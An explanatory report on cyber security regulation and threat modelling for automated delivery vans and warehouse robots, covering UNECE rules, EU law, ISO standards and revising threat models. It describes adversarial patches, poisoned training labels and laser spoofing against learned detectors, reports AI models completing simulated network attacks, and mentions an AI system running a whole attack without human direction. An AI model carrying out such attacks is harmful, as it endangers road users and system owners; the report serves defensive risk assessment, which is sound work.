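The annex's example of sensor manipulation is a magnet held near a gearbox sensor. The magnet changes what the sensor measures without breaking into any software, much as a sticker does. This makes it harder for a manufacturer to argue that a sticker is outside the regulation on the grounds that UNECE defines cyber security as protection from cyber threats to electrical or electronic components.

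The better reading is that the manufacturer must assess adversarial inputs and poisoning as "other relevant risks". The regulation also requires an appropriate alternative if a listed mitigation is irrelevant or insufficient. But nothing in the annex will prompt an assessor who works through it line by line to ask about either attack.

### Rules for automated driving

The EU already has approval rules for driverless vehicles. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (European Commission, 2022) covers goods vehicles that drive themselves in a predefined area or on a predefined route, so it suits the van. An amendment, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026), is also in force.

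The original text deals with security briefly, requiring protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with Regulation 155 and referring to Regulation 156 for updates. Separately, it requires operational safety, which covers hazards that arise without any fault, such as missed detections, bad weather and foreseeable misuse. An adversarial sticker does not fit neatly under either requirement, because the attacker causes a missed detection deliberately but without gaining access to the vehicle.

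The rules on recording data have a similar gap. The van must log events such as collisions, system failures, emergency manoeuvres and lane changes, along with the software version at the time. If it drives past an altered stop sign without incident, it may not trigger any of the events on the list. Regulation 155 requires data for investigating attempted attacks, but the manufacturer must work out which data would reveal this attack.

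The UN's vehicle forum approved new rules on automated driving in June 2026, in two versions. Regulation 185 is for countries that use UN type approval, and Global Technical Regulation 26 is for a wider group that includes the United States and China. Regulation 185 was not in force in December 2026. The official notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object, and the regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. UN News (2026) had expected it to take effect in about a month.

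According to the Japanese co-chair's account in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), both texts rely less on fixed pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its monitoring of vehicles in service, and a safety case, a structured argument that the system is safe. A manufacturer can include adversarial inputs in its safety case, but much then depends on whether the assessor asks about them. Under a proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, incident reports would cover any cyber security threat to a safety-relevant control unit and align with Regulation 155 where it applies.

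Governments are still discussing how to regulate the learned parts. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan proposed in October 2026 reviewing the rules for end-to-end systems because their decisions are hard to reproduce and trace after an accident. The same month, the Netherlands proposed an "AI management system" for manufacturers, covering training data, model development and changes to models. This would come closer to covering the labelling contractor than anything in Annex 5. Manufacturers would also not need a new approval for each model update, which would help an operator with weekly releases but require authorities to trust the manufacturer's own process.

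### The United States and China

US vehicle safety standards contain no general cyber security requirement. The road safety agency NHTSA publishes voluntary recommendations and can act against a safety defect, as the Jeep recall showed. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that the new global rules take effect in a country only if its government chooses to adopt them through its own legal process.

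NHTSA is also updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The fifteen topics it proposed in July 2026 include safety cases, remote assistance and data monitoring, but none has cyber security in its title. Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026) describes a broader trend towards lighter regulation. Starting with model year 2027, a binding Commerce Department security rule prohibits passenger vehicles from using certain connectivity and automated-driving software linked to China or Russia. The rule concerns suppliers, so it would still allow a detector trained in the United States on poisoned labels.

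China has mandatory national standards for vehicle cyber security (GB 44495) and software updates (GB 44496). They have applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026, and types approved earlier have until 2028 to comply. GB 44495 resembles Regulation 155 but adds specific technical requirements and tests. China's representative told the UN working group that the country's automated-driving rules build on the global draft and add more detailed provisions. Detailed tests make it harder to comply through documentation alone, but they cover only attacks for which someone has already written a test.

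### Four standards and one missed cyclist

Regulation 155 does not require any particular standard. It mentions ISO/SAE 21434 only in a footnote, which lists it with ISO 26262 and an earlier version of ISO 21448 as examples of standards an authority's assessors should know about. In practice, manufacturers follow these voluntary standards to produce evidence for approval.

Suppose the van fails to brake for a cyclist on a cargo bike. Which standard applies depends on the cause:

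| Cause | Standard |
|---|---|
| A faulty chip corrupts the detector's output | ISO 26262, functional safety |
| Everything works as designed, but low sun hides the bike | ISO 21448, safety of the intended functionality |
| The training data contains too few cargo bikes | ISO/PAS 8800, safety and artificial intelligence |
| Somebody has put an adversarial sticker on the bike | ISO/SAE 21434, cyber security |

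Pavlitska and colleagues checked these standards against their five limitations of neural networks and found that ISO 26262 covers none of them and ISO/SAE 21434 covers only one. They found the most comprehensive guidance in ISO/PAS 8800, which recommends redundancy, robustness tests and more varied training data. ISO published it in December 2024, not in 2022 as they state. It is a "publicly available specification", so it has not gone through the full process for an international standard. They also point to UL 4600, an American safety standard that explicitly covers adversarial weaknesses and requires manufacturers to justify their safety claims.

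The division by cause works badly for the sticker attack. The security team can rate the attack, but the remedies are more training data, a second sensor or a change to the planner, and these belong to the safety teams, who may have closed their analysis after showing that the detector handles ordinary cargo bikes. Unless the manufacturer makes one person responsible for the weakness under all four standards, each team can meet its standard while the weakness remains.

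The same problem arises earlier, when an attacker poisons the training data. ISO/PAS 8800 leads engineers to check whether the data represents road conditions, and a dataset containing 200 maliciously altered clips can pass that check. The security analysis will also miss the clips if its item definition covers only the vehicle.

Breier and Hou note that ISO/SAE PAS 8475, a companion to ISO/SAE 21434, was still "under publication" in October 2026. It develops the cyber security assurance levels introduced in ISO/SAE 21434, which determine how rigorous the security work must be. It also adds "targeted attack feasibility", the feasibility rating an attack should have once the defences are in place. For the van, engineers could set a target of "low" for the stop-sign patch, then test whether the map and lidar checks achieve it. Breier and Hou still used the 2021 edition of ISO/SAE 21434.

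### Robots

A warehouse in the EU might use a robot arm on a wheeled base to move boxes, with a learned detector that slows the arm when a worker comes near. None of the vehicle regulations apply to this robot, and most of the rules that do apply are only starting to take effect.

**The Machinery Regulation**, (EU) 2023/1230, replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027. It requires manufacturers to protect safety-critical software and data from accidental or deliberate corruption. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard, and the machine must keep evidence of changes to its safety software.

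The regulation also requires an outside assessment of safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". This clearly covers a detector that keeps learning in the warehouse, but a manufacturer could argue that it excludes a detector with fixed weights, even though both have the same weakness to adversarial patches.

**The Cyber Resilience Act**, (EU) 2024/2847, covers most products with software or a digital connection. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to give an early warning within 24 hours of learning about a severe security incident or a vulnerability in their product that attackers are exploiting. The other duties, which start on 11 December 2027, include a risk assessment, secure default settings, a process for handling reported flaws, and security updates, normally for at least five years.

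These duties would address many of the problems found in the Unitree robot dog, such as the shared key and the weak default login. A published demonstration of a flaw would not by itself trigger the 24-hour warning, because criminals may not have used the flaw. The Act excludes vehicles covered by the EU's vehicle safety rules, so it does not apply to the van.

**The AI Act**, (EU) 2024/1689, lists the attacks that Annex 5 omits. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have measures, where appropriate, against data poisoning, tampering with pretrained components, and adversarial examples. An AI system in machinery is high-risk if it is a safety component and the law requires an outside assessment. The robot's detector is probably high-risk if it counts as self-evolving under the Machinery Regulation.

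Article 15 does not apply directly to the van. The Act lists road vehicles separately and, for them, only requires the Commission to take the high-risk requirements into account when writing future vehicle rules. Pavlitska and colleagues describe automated driving as a high-risk application under the Act but leave out this exception.

The Act's rules for high-risk AI in products such as machinery were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying this to August 2028 at the latest. The amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has entered into force, according to a headline on ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The robot's maker should check the amended text for the final date and for any change in how the Act applies to machinery.

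Two voluntary standards offer practical help. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, which covers industrial robots and the workplaces that use them but not consumer robots, added cyber security requirements for cases where an attack could affect safety. IEC 62443, a series on the security of industrial control systems, divides a site into zones joined by controlled connections. It grades protection from level 1, against casual misuse, to level 4, against skilled attackers with extensive resources. Zones work well for the robot's network, but a network diagram wouldn't show the camera as an entry point, even though a pattern printed on a box can reach the detector through it.

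The table shows how the duties differ between the two machines in the EU.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Delivery van | Indoor robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulations 155 and 156 | In force | Apply | Do not apply |
| EU rules on driverless vehicles | In force | Apply | Do not apply |
| UN Regulation 185 | Approved, not yet in force | Will be relevant | Will not apply |
| Machinery Regulation | Applies from 20 January 2027 | Only to machinery mounted on the van | Will apply |
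| Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties apply; the rest from December 2027 | Does not apply | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Not yet applicable to AI in products | Only through future vehicle rules | Probably, if the detector needs outside assessment |
| ISO and IEC standards | Voluntary | Evidence for approval | Evidence of conformity |

Small delivery robots that use the pavement do not fit neatly into either column. UN expert groups concluded that they may need their own vehicle category, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

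### Better practice and paper compliance

Regulation 155 has changed what manufacturers do. Porsche stopped selling the petrol Macan in the EU in 2024 because it did not think redesigning the car's electronics to comply was worthwhile. Manufacturers that keep selling cars now need people who monitor attacks, records of how they treated each risk, and a way to question suppliers. Annex 5 also makes well-known mistakes, such as open debug ports, hard to overlook. These are improvements, but they do not show that successful attacks have become rarer.

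The approval process can also miss a risk that the manufacturer has rated too low. The authority checks the manufacturer's documents and then tests a sample of the security measures, focusing on risks rated high in the assessment. If the manufacturer has given the stop-sign patch a risk value of 2 by calling it a physical attack, the authority is less likely to include the patch in its sample and discover the mistake.

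The assurance levels in ISO/SAE 21434 can make this error worse. Breier and Hou point out that the standard's example bases these levels on impact and attack vector, and gives physical attacks the lowest level for any impact. A physical attack that could kill someone gets level 2 out of 4. The manufacturer would therefore do less rigorous work on the entry whose rating is most doubtful.

Outsiders can rarely spot such errors. Czekster (2025), in *Showcasing standards and approaches for cybersecurity, safety, and privacy issues*, notes that organisations seldom share their threat models, mainly because they fear helping attackers or competitors. That fear is reasonable, but the secrecy means that two manufacturers could give the same patch opposite ratings and both obtain approval without either learning of the difference.

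Regulation 155 requires authorities to share the methods and criteria they use to judge manufacturers, and lets them comment on each other's. An authority could use this exchange to state how it expects manufacturers to rate the risks from adversarial inputs and training data. Until one does, the van's maker can add both to its copy of the Annex 5 list and ask the authority to include them in its sample of tests.

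## How is a threat model revised when the system or the attacks change?

Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to keep their risk assessments current, but someone still has to notice when an entry is out of date. A feasibility rating can become wrong within a few months even if nobody edits the document.

The developer may have changed the system by retraining a model, adding a sensor, replacing the planner or widening the operational design domain (the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the van is meant to work). Outside the system, a researcher may have published an attack, somebody may have found a flaw in a software library, or the necessary equipment may have become cheaper. Alerts, incidents and failed tests may also show that the entry was wrong all along.

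The operator schedules its own changes, so it can review the threat model before each release. Changes from outside come without notice, so someone has to look for them. Evidence from operation is already in the vans' logs, but it is mixed in with thousands of harmless errors.

### What AI tools do to an attacker's time and skill

Feasibility ratings depend on how long an attack takes and how much expertise it needs, and AI tools may reduce both. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, measures the length of hacking tasks by the time a human expert would need. In February 2026 the institute estimated that the length of tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, exceeded that trend. Mythos Preview also completed both of the institute's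 simulated attacks on company networks, one in 6 of 10 attempts and the other in 3 of 10. Those networks had no defences running, and the attacker started with access to them.

The most direct evidence on robots comes from *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave an AI tool the product names of a lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window cleaner, and it helped them find 38 flaws in about seven hours. They estimate that experts would have needed 33 hours. The comparison is rough because people guided the tool, the researchers didn't control the timing, and several of them work for the company that makes the tool. The paper's figures don't support the abstract's claim of a saving of months.

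On the attack-potential scale, a drop from 33 hours to 7 changes the score by at most one point, while a drop in required expertise from expert to layman changes it by six. The evidence for such a drop in expertise is thin. In *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), one researcher with a systems engineering background and no hacking experience solved four of five competition challenges with the same AI tool. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) found that AI errors were more common among participants with little or no AI expertise (42%) than among experts (17%). For ordinary software flaws, the van's analyst could reasonably lower "expert" to "proficient", but not yet to "layman".

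Estimates of how quickly attackers use a newly disclosed flaw vary widely. Help Net Security's *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (2026) cites the security company Rapid7's average of three days for high-severity flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* cites a median of 80 days, down from 120 in 2025, from the company VulnCheck. CERT-EU's *AI is changing the economics of vulnerability discovery. Defenders should adapt now* cites a Google estimate of minus seven days, meaning that on average attacks began before a patch existed. The Rapid7 and VulnCheck figures cover different sets of flaws, since Rapid7 tracked 43 newly exploited serious flaws, whereas VulnCheck counted every flaw it added to its catalogue of exploited flaws in half a year.

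For servers that anyone on the internet can reach, the operator should plan around the short estimates. If the vans update once a week, a finished fix waits 3.5 days on average before it goes out, which is longer than Rapid7's figure of three days. NCSC, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects AI to further shorten the time between a flaw's disclosure and its exploitation by 2027.

However, attackers use few of the flaws that are disclosed, and so far AI has increased the number of disclosures for defenders to read more than the number of attacks. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), Google counted 5,045 disclosures in January 2026 and 10,740 in August, but saw attackers use only 0.23% of the year's total. VulnCheck found that attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws discovered with AI, or 1.3%, about the same share as for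 other flaws in its data. Only 8% of the threat reports that Rapid7 tracked described AI as a working part of an attack.

None of these measurements involved printed patches or lasers. According to a commentary from RUSI, a British defence research institute, human attackers will probably keep an advantage in niche skills and in operations that combine computers with physical action, even once both sides have such tools. The operator should therefore re-rate the customer app, the dispatch servers and the update system first, and leave the roadside entries until there is evidence about them.

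### Where news of an attack comes from

Vulnerability feeds are useful only if the operator knows which software its vans contain. Ma notes that architecture diagrams don't show which version of a library is running, so the operator needs a separate list of components and versions, regenerated with every release. A program can then compare the list with each day's disclosures.

The comparison should include the servers. Google counted 212 flaws disclosed in 2026 in software that runs AI models for users, and some of these flaws could let an intruder copy a model's weights. If an intruder copied the van operator's weights, every entry that assumes a black-box attacker would need a new rating, even though nothing on the vans had changed.

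Public sources on attacks against the models themselves are sparse. In *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues (2026) counted 40 vulnerabilities and 10 reports in AVID, an open database of AI flaws. Only two of the reports were from 2025. The AI Incident Database has 1,366 distinct incidents, but most of its records leave out optional details such as the attacker's intent and the cause of the failure. Krawczyk and colleagues consider MITRE ATLAS the most suitable for direct use in a threat feed.

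Catalogues also lag behind attackers. The AI developer Anthropic matched 13,873 observations of malicious activity to MITRE ATT&CK, the catalogue of conventional attack methods on which ATLAS is modelled. Every observation fitted a category, but the catalogue had none for an AI system that runs a whole attack without human direction. Some flaws never reach a database. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues decided not to request official identifiers for the 38 flaws they found, and one of the three manufacturers told them that it wasn't accepting vulnerability reports. An operator of one of those robots who relied on the official records would not have learned about these flaws.

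The van's logs are the best source of information on stickers and spoofed signals, if someone can sort them. Suppose a fleet records 1,000 conflicts between camera and lidar every day, spread evenly over 20,000 junctions. At two minutes each, reviewing them all would take 33 hours a day. If staff review only junctions with three or more conflicts in one day, chance alone would produce such a junction about once every two and a half days. Real errors are more clustered, for example where a branch hangs over a sign, so the list would be longer, but still short enough for a person to check. This rule would miss an attacker who targets a single van once.

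### Writing down what each rating depends on

When something does change, the operator needs to know which of perhaps several hundred entries it affects. The analyst can make this answerable by recording, beside each entry, the assumptions that its rating rests on. The entry for a printed pattern that hides a cyclist might rest on four:

- The attacker doesn't have the detector's weights.
- The van drives only in daylight.
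- The lidar reports the cyclist independently of the cameras.
- Release 42 missed the cyclist in 3% of test runs with the pattern and 1% without it.

Each assumption needs a date, its evidence and the name of someone who would know if it stopped being true. If $A_i$ is the set of assumptions behind entry $i$, and $T_c$ is the set that a change $c$ might break, the entries to review are

$$R(c) = \{\, i : A_i \cap T_c \neq \emptyset \,\}$$

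The formula says only that an entry needs review if it shares at least one assumption with the change. A revision then goes as follows:

1. The engineer proposing the change, or the analyst who has read about an attack, lists the assumptions it might break.
2. The analyst pulls out every entry that rests on them, and looks for new entries that the change makes possible.
3. The analyst rates the affected attack paths again.
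4. Testers repeat the tests behind those ratings and add tests for the new entries.
5. The release waits until the results are in and a named person has accepted the remaining risk.

The procedure can fail at the start if engineers do not realise that their change affects security. An engineer who moves a camera ten centimetres to make room for a wiper is unlikely to think about adversarial patches. The analyst should therefore also review a few randomly chosen entries at each release, and the whole threat model at least once a year.

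Discarded threats need records too. In their demonstration of TARA 2.0, Benyahya and colleagues started with 550 threats that a Microsoft tool had generated for an automated vehicle's main driving computer, and cut them to 40 scenarios. They removed duplicates, as well as threats that existing security controls could adequately handle. Removing the handled threats is a sensible way to keep the list manageable, but a later update might weaken those controls. If the operator hasn't recorded why each threat was removed, nothing will prompt anyone to restore it when the control no longer works.

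Waiting for test results also conflicts with the need to fix known flaws within days. The operator can reduce this problem by keeping security fixes separate from new model weights. Correcting a library without changing the weights affects only the entries that depend on that library, so testers can finish in hours. Until then, the operator may be able to switch off the vulnerable service.

### A new planner and night deliveries

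Suppose the operator replaces the van's detector and planner with one end-to-end model that uses both camera images and lidar points. It adds a simple program that rejects any path leading into an obstacle that the lidar reports. It also wants to start delivering at night. The analyst goes through the entries and their assumptions:

| Entry | Assumption affected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key signs a forged update | None | Stands |
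| False satellite signal shifts the van's position | None, if the position filter and map check stay the same | Stands |
| Another onboard program sends the planner a false list of objects | The planner accepts a list of objects | Falls, once engineers confirm that the channel is gone |
| Contractor's employee deletes cyclist labels | The driving model learns from labels | Falls, if no labels remain anywhere in training |
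| Printed pattern hides a cyclist | Tests used the old detector in daylight | Stands, but needs new tests and a new rating |
| Laser hides a pedestrian from the lidar | The cameras still see the pedestrian, and a separate detector reports it | Stands, with a higher rating until tests show otherwise |
| Box at the kerb keeps the van stopped | Passers-by would notice the thief | Stands, with a higher rating at night |
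| Projector puts false markings on the road | The van drives only in daylight | Appears |
| Pattern on a parked car tips the model towards an unsafe path | No component chose a path directly from images | Appears |

Removing an entry from the threat model can save the operator money, so it should require as much proof as adding one. Before the entry for the false list of objects is removed, engineers have to check in the running software, not just on the diagram, that the old message channel is gone. The analyst should then archive the entry, since engineers may later bring back the list of objects to make the learned model easier to inspect.

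The laser entry is easy to overlook because the lidar hasn't changed. Before, when a laser flooded the lidar, a camera-based detector could still report the pedestrian. Now the same flooding can mislead both the end-to-end model and the program that checks its paths, and the cameras contribute less in the dark.

Widening the operational design domain can change a rating by itself, as the projector entry shows. In daylight, the attacker would have had to find an unusually dark spot, so the analyst might rate the window of opportunity as difficult, which scores 10 points. At night the window is easy, which scores 1 point. An attack with a total of 18 points would fall to 9, and its feasibility would rise from medium to high.

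Staffing can matter in a similar way. TARA 2.0 adds the level of automation to the five usual feasibility factors because a supervising person can interrupt an attack. In the paper's example, where an attacker injects false position data into the vehicle's internal network, the rating can rise from medium to high when the vehicle moves from level 4 to level 5. A level 4 vehicle drives itself under limited conditions, and a remote or onboard operator may step in, while a level 5 vehicle must drive anywhere without human help. The van would stay at level 4 at night, but if one remote employee watched 50 vans instead of 10, the same reasoning would apply because that employee would be less able to interrupt an attack. Benyahya and colleagues chose the factor's values by judgement, so it is better used as a reminder to ask about supervision than as a measurement.

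TARA 2.0 rates impact for each attack path, whereas ISO/SAE 21434 rates it for each damage scenario. This makes revision easier, because the analyst can change the rating of one path without changing the others.

If the new planner and night driving are introduced together and the tests go badly, nobody will know which change caused the poor results. The operator can avoid this by releasing the planner for daytime use first, then using those results as a baseline when extending it to night driving.

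### Retraining changes behaviour but not the diagram

Engineers are unlikely to miss a new planner, because they have to redraw the system diagram for it. Weekly retraining changes only the numbers in the weights file and leaves the sensors, data flows, file names and message formats the same. A company that reviews its threat model only when the design changes would therefore put out 52 retrained versions a year without reviewing any of them, even though one might have made the van far easier to deceive.

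Analysts should treat attack test results as assumptions about the release tested. For example, the threat model's entry for a printed pattern that makes the perception model miss a cyclist might rely on how often release 42 missed the cyclist. If release 43's weights file has a different hash, that assumption no longer holds. Detecting the change requires no judgement, because it only involves comparing hashes. The team repeats a fixed set of attack tests on every release, and an analyst gets involved only if the results change.

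If the operator compares each release only with the one before, small losses can add up unnoticed. For example, if the operator tolerates a rise of two percentage points in the miss rate, a model that gets one point worse each week passes every comparison and is 20 points worse after 20 weeks. A drifting satellite signal can get past the van's position filter in the same way. Also comparing each release with a fixed reference release would stop the decline in the third week, when the total rise reaches three points.

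Chance can also hide a change. With 100 independent test runs per release and a true miss rate of 10%, the difference between two equally good releases has a standard deviation of about four points, so a rise of two points could easily be chance. With 10,000 independent runs, the standard deviation falls to about 0.4 points. The operator can run that many tests on recorded clips but not on a closed track, so the weekly tests have to be mostly in software, with track tests only for the few paths where the software results have shifted.

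Old attacks also become weaker tests as the model changes. A pattern designed against release 42 may fail against release 43 only because the weights have changed, while a new pattern designed against release 43 would work just as well. Testers therefore need to generate some new patterns for each release. They should also keep some patterns out of training, or the model may learn to recognise only the test patterns.

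### ACTISM and a published Tesla flaw

Huang, Poskitt and Shar (2024), in *ACTISM*, built a method for updating threat models when new information arrives. It combines STRIDE, attack trees, CVSS scores and an automotive risk method called HEAVENS in eight steps:

1. Identify the assets.
2. Draw the data-flow diagrams.
3. Model the cyber and physical threats.
4. Rate their impact.
5. Model the attacks with an attack tree.
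6. Rate the attacks' feasibility.
7. Combine the ratings into risks.
8. Review, update and repeat.

Their example is the infotainment system of a Tesla car, which handles maps, media and phone connections. One threat in the model, number 9146, was that someone with physical access would analyse the system's firmware to find sensitive data. In 2023 other researchers published a way to take full control of such systems with physical access. Huang and colleagues simulated how a manufacturer would revise its model after the disclosure. The assets, the diagram and the attack tree stayed the same, and only the ratings changed:

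| Rating of threat 9146 | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| CVSS score | 3.9 | 6.4 |
| Feasibility | Low | Medium |
| Impact score | 0.0077 | 0.1692 |
| Impact | Low | High |
| Risk | Medium | High |

The impact score is again a weighted sum of the four impact categories, but only safety gets extra weight:

$$I = \frac{10\,i_s + i_o + i_f + i_p}{1300}$$

Before the disclosure, only privacy counted, with a value of 10. Afterwards, privacy rose to 100 and the other three impacts to 10 each. Huang and colleagues call those three impacts "Low", but their scale gives low impact a value of 1. Correcting this gives a score of 0.086, which is still in the high band.

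A more serious problem is that Huang and colleagues use the whole CVSS score as the feasibility rating. That score includes how much damage an attack does, which the impact rating already counts, as well as how easy the attack is. The disclosure changed none of the factors for ease, since the attack still needed physical access, was still complex, and still required some user action. Publishing a working attack would have raised the score to only about 4.2, just inside the medium band. The rest of the rise to 6.4 reflects worse consequences.

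The CVSS method in ISO/SAE 21434 avoids this double counting because it uses only the factors that describe how easy an attack is. It rates this threat at 0.38, or very low feasibility, both before and after the disclosure. Because the score stays the same when a theoretical attack is publicly demonstrated, the method is of little use for revising a threat model. The attack-potential rating can change, because the analyst can switch from the first attacker's rating to a follower's.

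Copying ratings by hand also introduces mistakes. The feasibility of an attack that floods the car's central gateway is medium in one of the paper's tables but high in the next, which raises the attack's risk from high to extreme.

Huang and colleagues also surveyed 16 security practitioners from a range of industries in Singapore. On a five-point scale, they scored ACTISM an average of 4.5 for relevance, 4.7 for combining cyber and physical threats, and 4.1 for identifying those threats accurately. Some worried that it depends on a constant supply of threat intelligence, that it is harder to use than other methods, and that companies without good information would get false positives. The practitioners were judging a description of the method, and nobody has yet measured whether a company that uses it updates its ratings sooner or more correctly than one that doesn't.

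### DefenseWeaver writes the attack trees

ACTISM relies on people to write the attack tree, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security*, used language models to write it. Their system, DefenseWeaver, takes a description of the components, including chips, software versions and connections, and a threat scenario with an entry point and a target. A conventional program finds every route from the entry point to the target and splits each route by component. One language-model agent proposes attacks on each piece, another joins the pieces into a tree and sends back those that don't fit, and a third rates feasibility and risk. The version they tested used GPT-4, a model from 2023.

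Yang and colleagues tried it in four industrial projects, on the body controllers of two cars (which operate functions such as door locks), the cockpit controller of a third, and the keyless entry system of a fourth. They report that penetration tests confirmed 11 critical attack paths, which the manufacturers and suppliers then fixed. But the appendix shows that on two of these paths, the testers connected to a chip's debug port and could not read the firmware because it was protected, so nine is a fairer count of attacks that worked.

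The two body controllers show why a tool like DefenseWeaver could help with revision. In both cars the attack ran from the infotainment system through a gateway to the controller, so a general diagram would show the same path for both. But one gateway had an outdated software library with a known flaw, while the other had a newer library and an exposed maintenance connection. DefenseWeaver gave the two cars different attack trees. If a supplier updated the library in the first car, the operator could change one line of the description, regenerate the tree and see which paths were gone. Users can also reuse the parts of a tree that an update doesn't affect.

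It took an average of 0.43 minutes per tree, against 36 minutes for human experts. Seven experts scored the trees from 1 to 4, without scoring their own:

| Quality | DefenseWeaver | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Sound logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Fit with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Level of detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |

These scores measure how good the trees looked to reviewers. Yang and colleagues didn't count how many real attack paths each side had missed, which an operator would most want to know. Users also have to supply the threat scenarios, so the tool won't cover a labelling contractor unless somebody has already thought of it.

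None of the four projects included a learned perception or planning component. DefenseWeaver could add the new planner's software and connections to the van's trees, but the trees would not reflect a retraining, because the system description they are built from would be the same in both weeks.

### How much of the revision to automate

The workload is a strong reason to automate some of the revision. One of Yang and colleagues' examples has about 100 threat scenarios. Redrawing all the trees by hand, at 36 minutes each, would take 60 hours, and doing so for every weekly release would occupy nearly two full-time analysts. DefenseWeaver would redraw them in 43 minutes, but a person spending ten minutes checking each tree would still need about 17 hours. The assumption records save more time than the faster drawing does, because a typical release might affect only ten of the 100 scenarios.

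Generating threat lists faster can move the backlog to the people who review them. CERT-EU describes how the volume of reports overwhelmed the people who sort and fix flaws in open-source software. The widely used cURL project closed its reward programme for such reports in January 2026 for similar reasons. Benyahya and colleagues' 550 threats for one computer came from an older, rule-based tool, and newer tools can produce far more.

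Missed threats are harder to notice than false alarms. *CyberLLM* (2026) tested automated review on nine pieces of automotive code containing 47 planted flaws. Fixed rules found 34% of the flaws, and adding a language model raised this to about 70%, with no false alarms on clean code. The review still missed about 14 flaws, and a team that saw no false alarms might trust the tool too much. The test also used only ordinary code, so it did not assess whether the tool could find a backdoor in a model's weights.

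Benyahya and colleagues conclude that a TARA cannot yet be fully automated, because people have to define the system, connect damage to threats and judge the results. They propose an "objectivity index" for each rating, the average of four scores between 0 and 1: the experts' certainty, whether several groups took part, whether they used measurable tools, and their impartiality. The experts score themselves, which limits the index's value, but the operator could still use it to have a second analyst review the lowest-scoring entries first.

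Repeated tests are the safest part of the revision to automate, because a failed test is easy to check. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (2026) lists a tool that uses language models to turn attack trees into executable security tests. The van's operator could let such tools write tests and propose new threat model entries, but require a person to approve any change that lowers a rating or removes an entry. Deletions need more scrutiny than additions because a wrongly deleted entry may stay missing for years, while an unnecessary one takes an hour to review.

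Huang and colleagues say a vehicle system usually lasts 10 to 20 years or longer. Over 15 years of weekly releases, the van's threat model would be reviewed 780 times. If each review had a 1% chance of missing something important, the chance of at least one miss would be 41% in the first year and practically certain over the whole period. The main purpose of the yearly review of the whole model is to catch what the weekly reviews missed.

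The analysts, the suppliers and the tools will all change in that time. Huang and colleagues suggest storing the attributes of vulnerabilities in a standard format such as XML or JSON. Such a format would also suit the assumption records, so that another tool can read them in 2041. Each assumption should also have an expiry date. "No public attack on this lidar" might be valid for six months, after which the analyst checks it again even if no alert has arrived.
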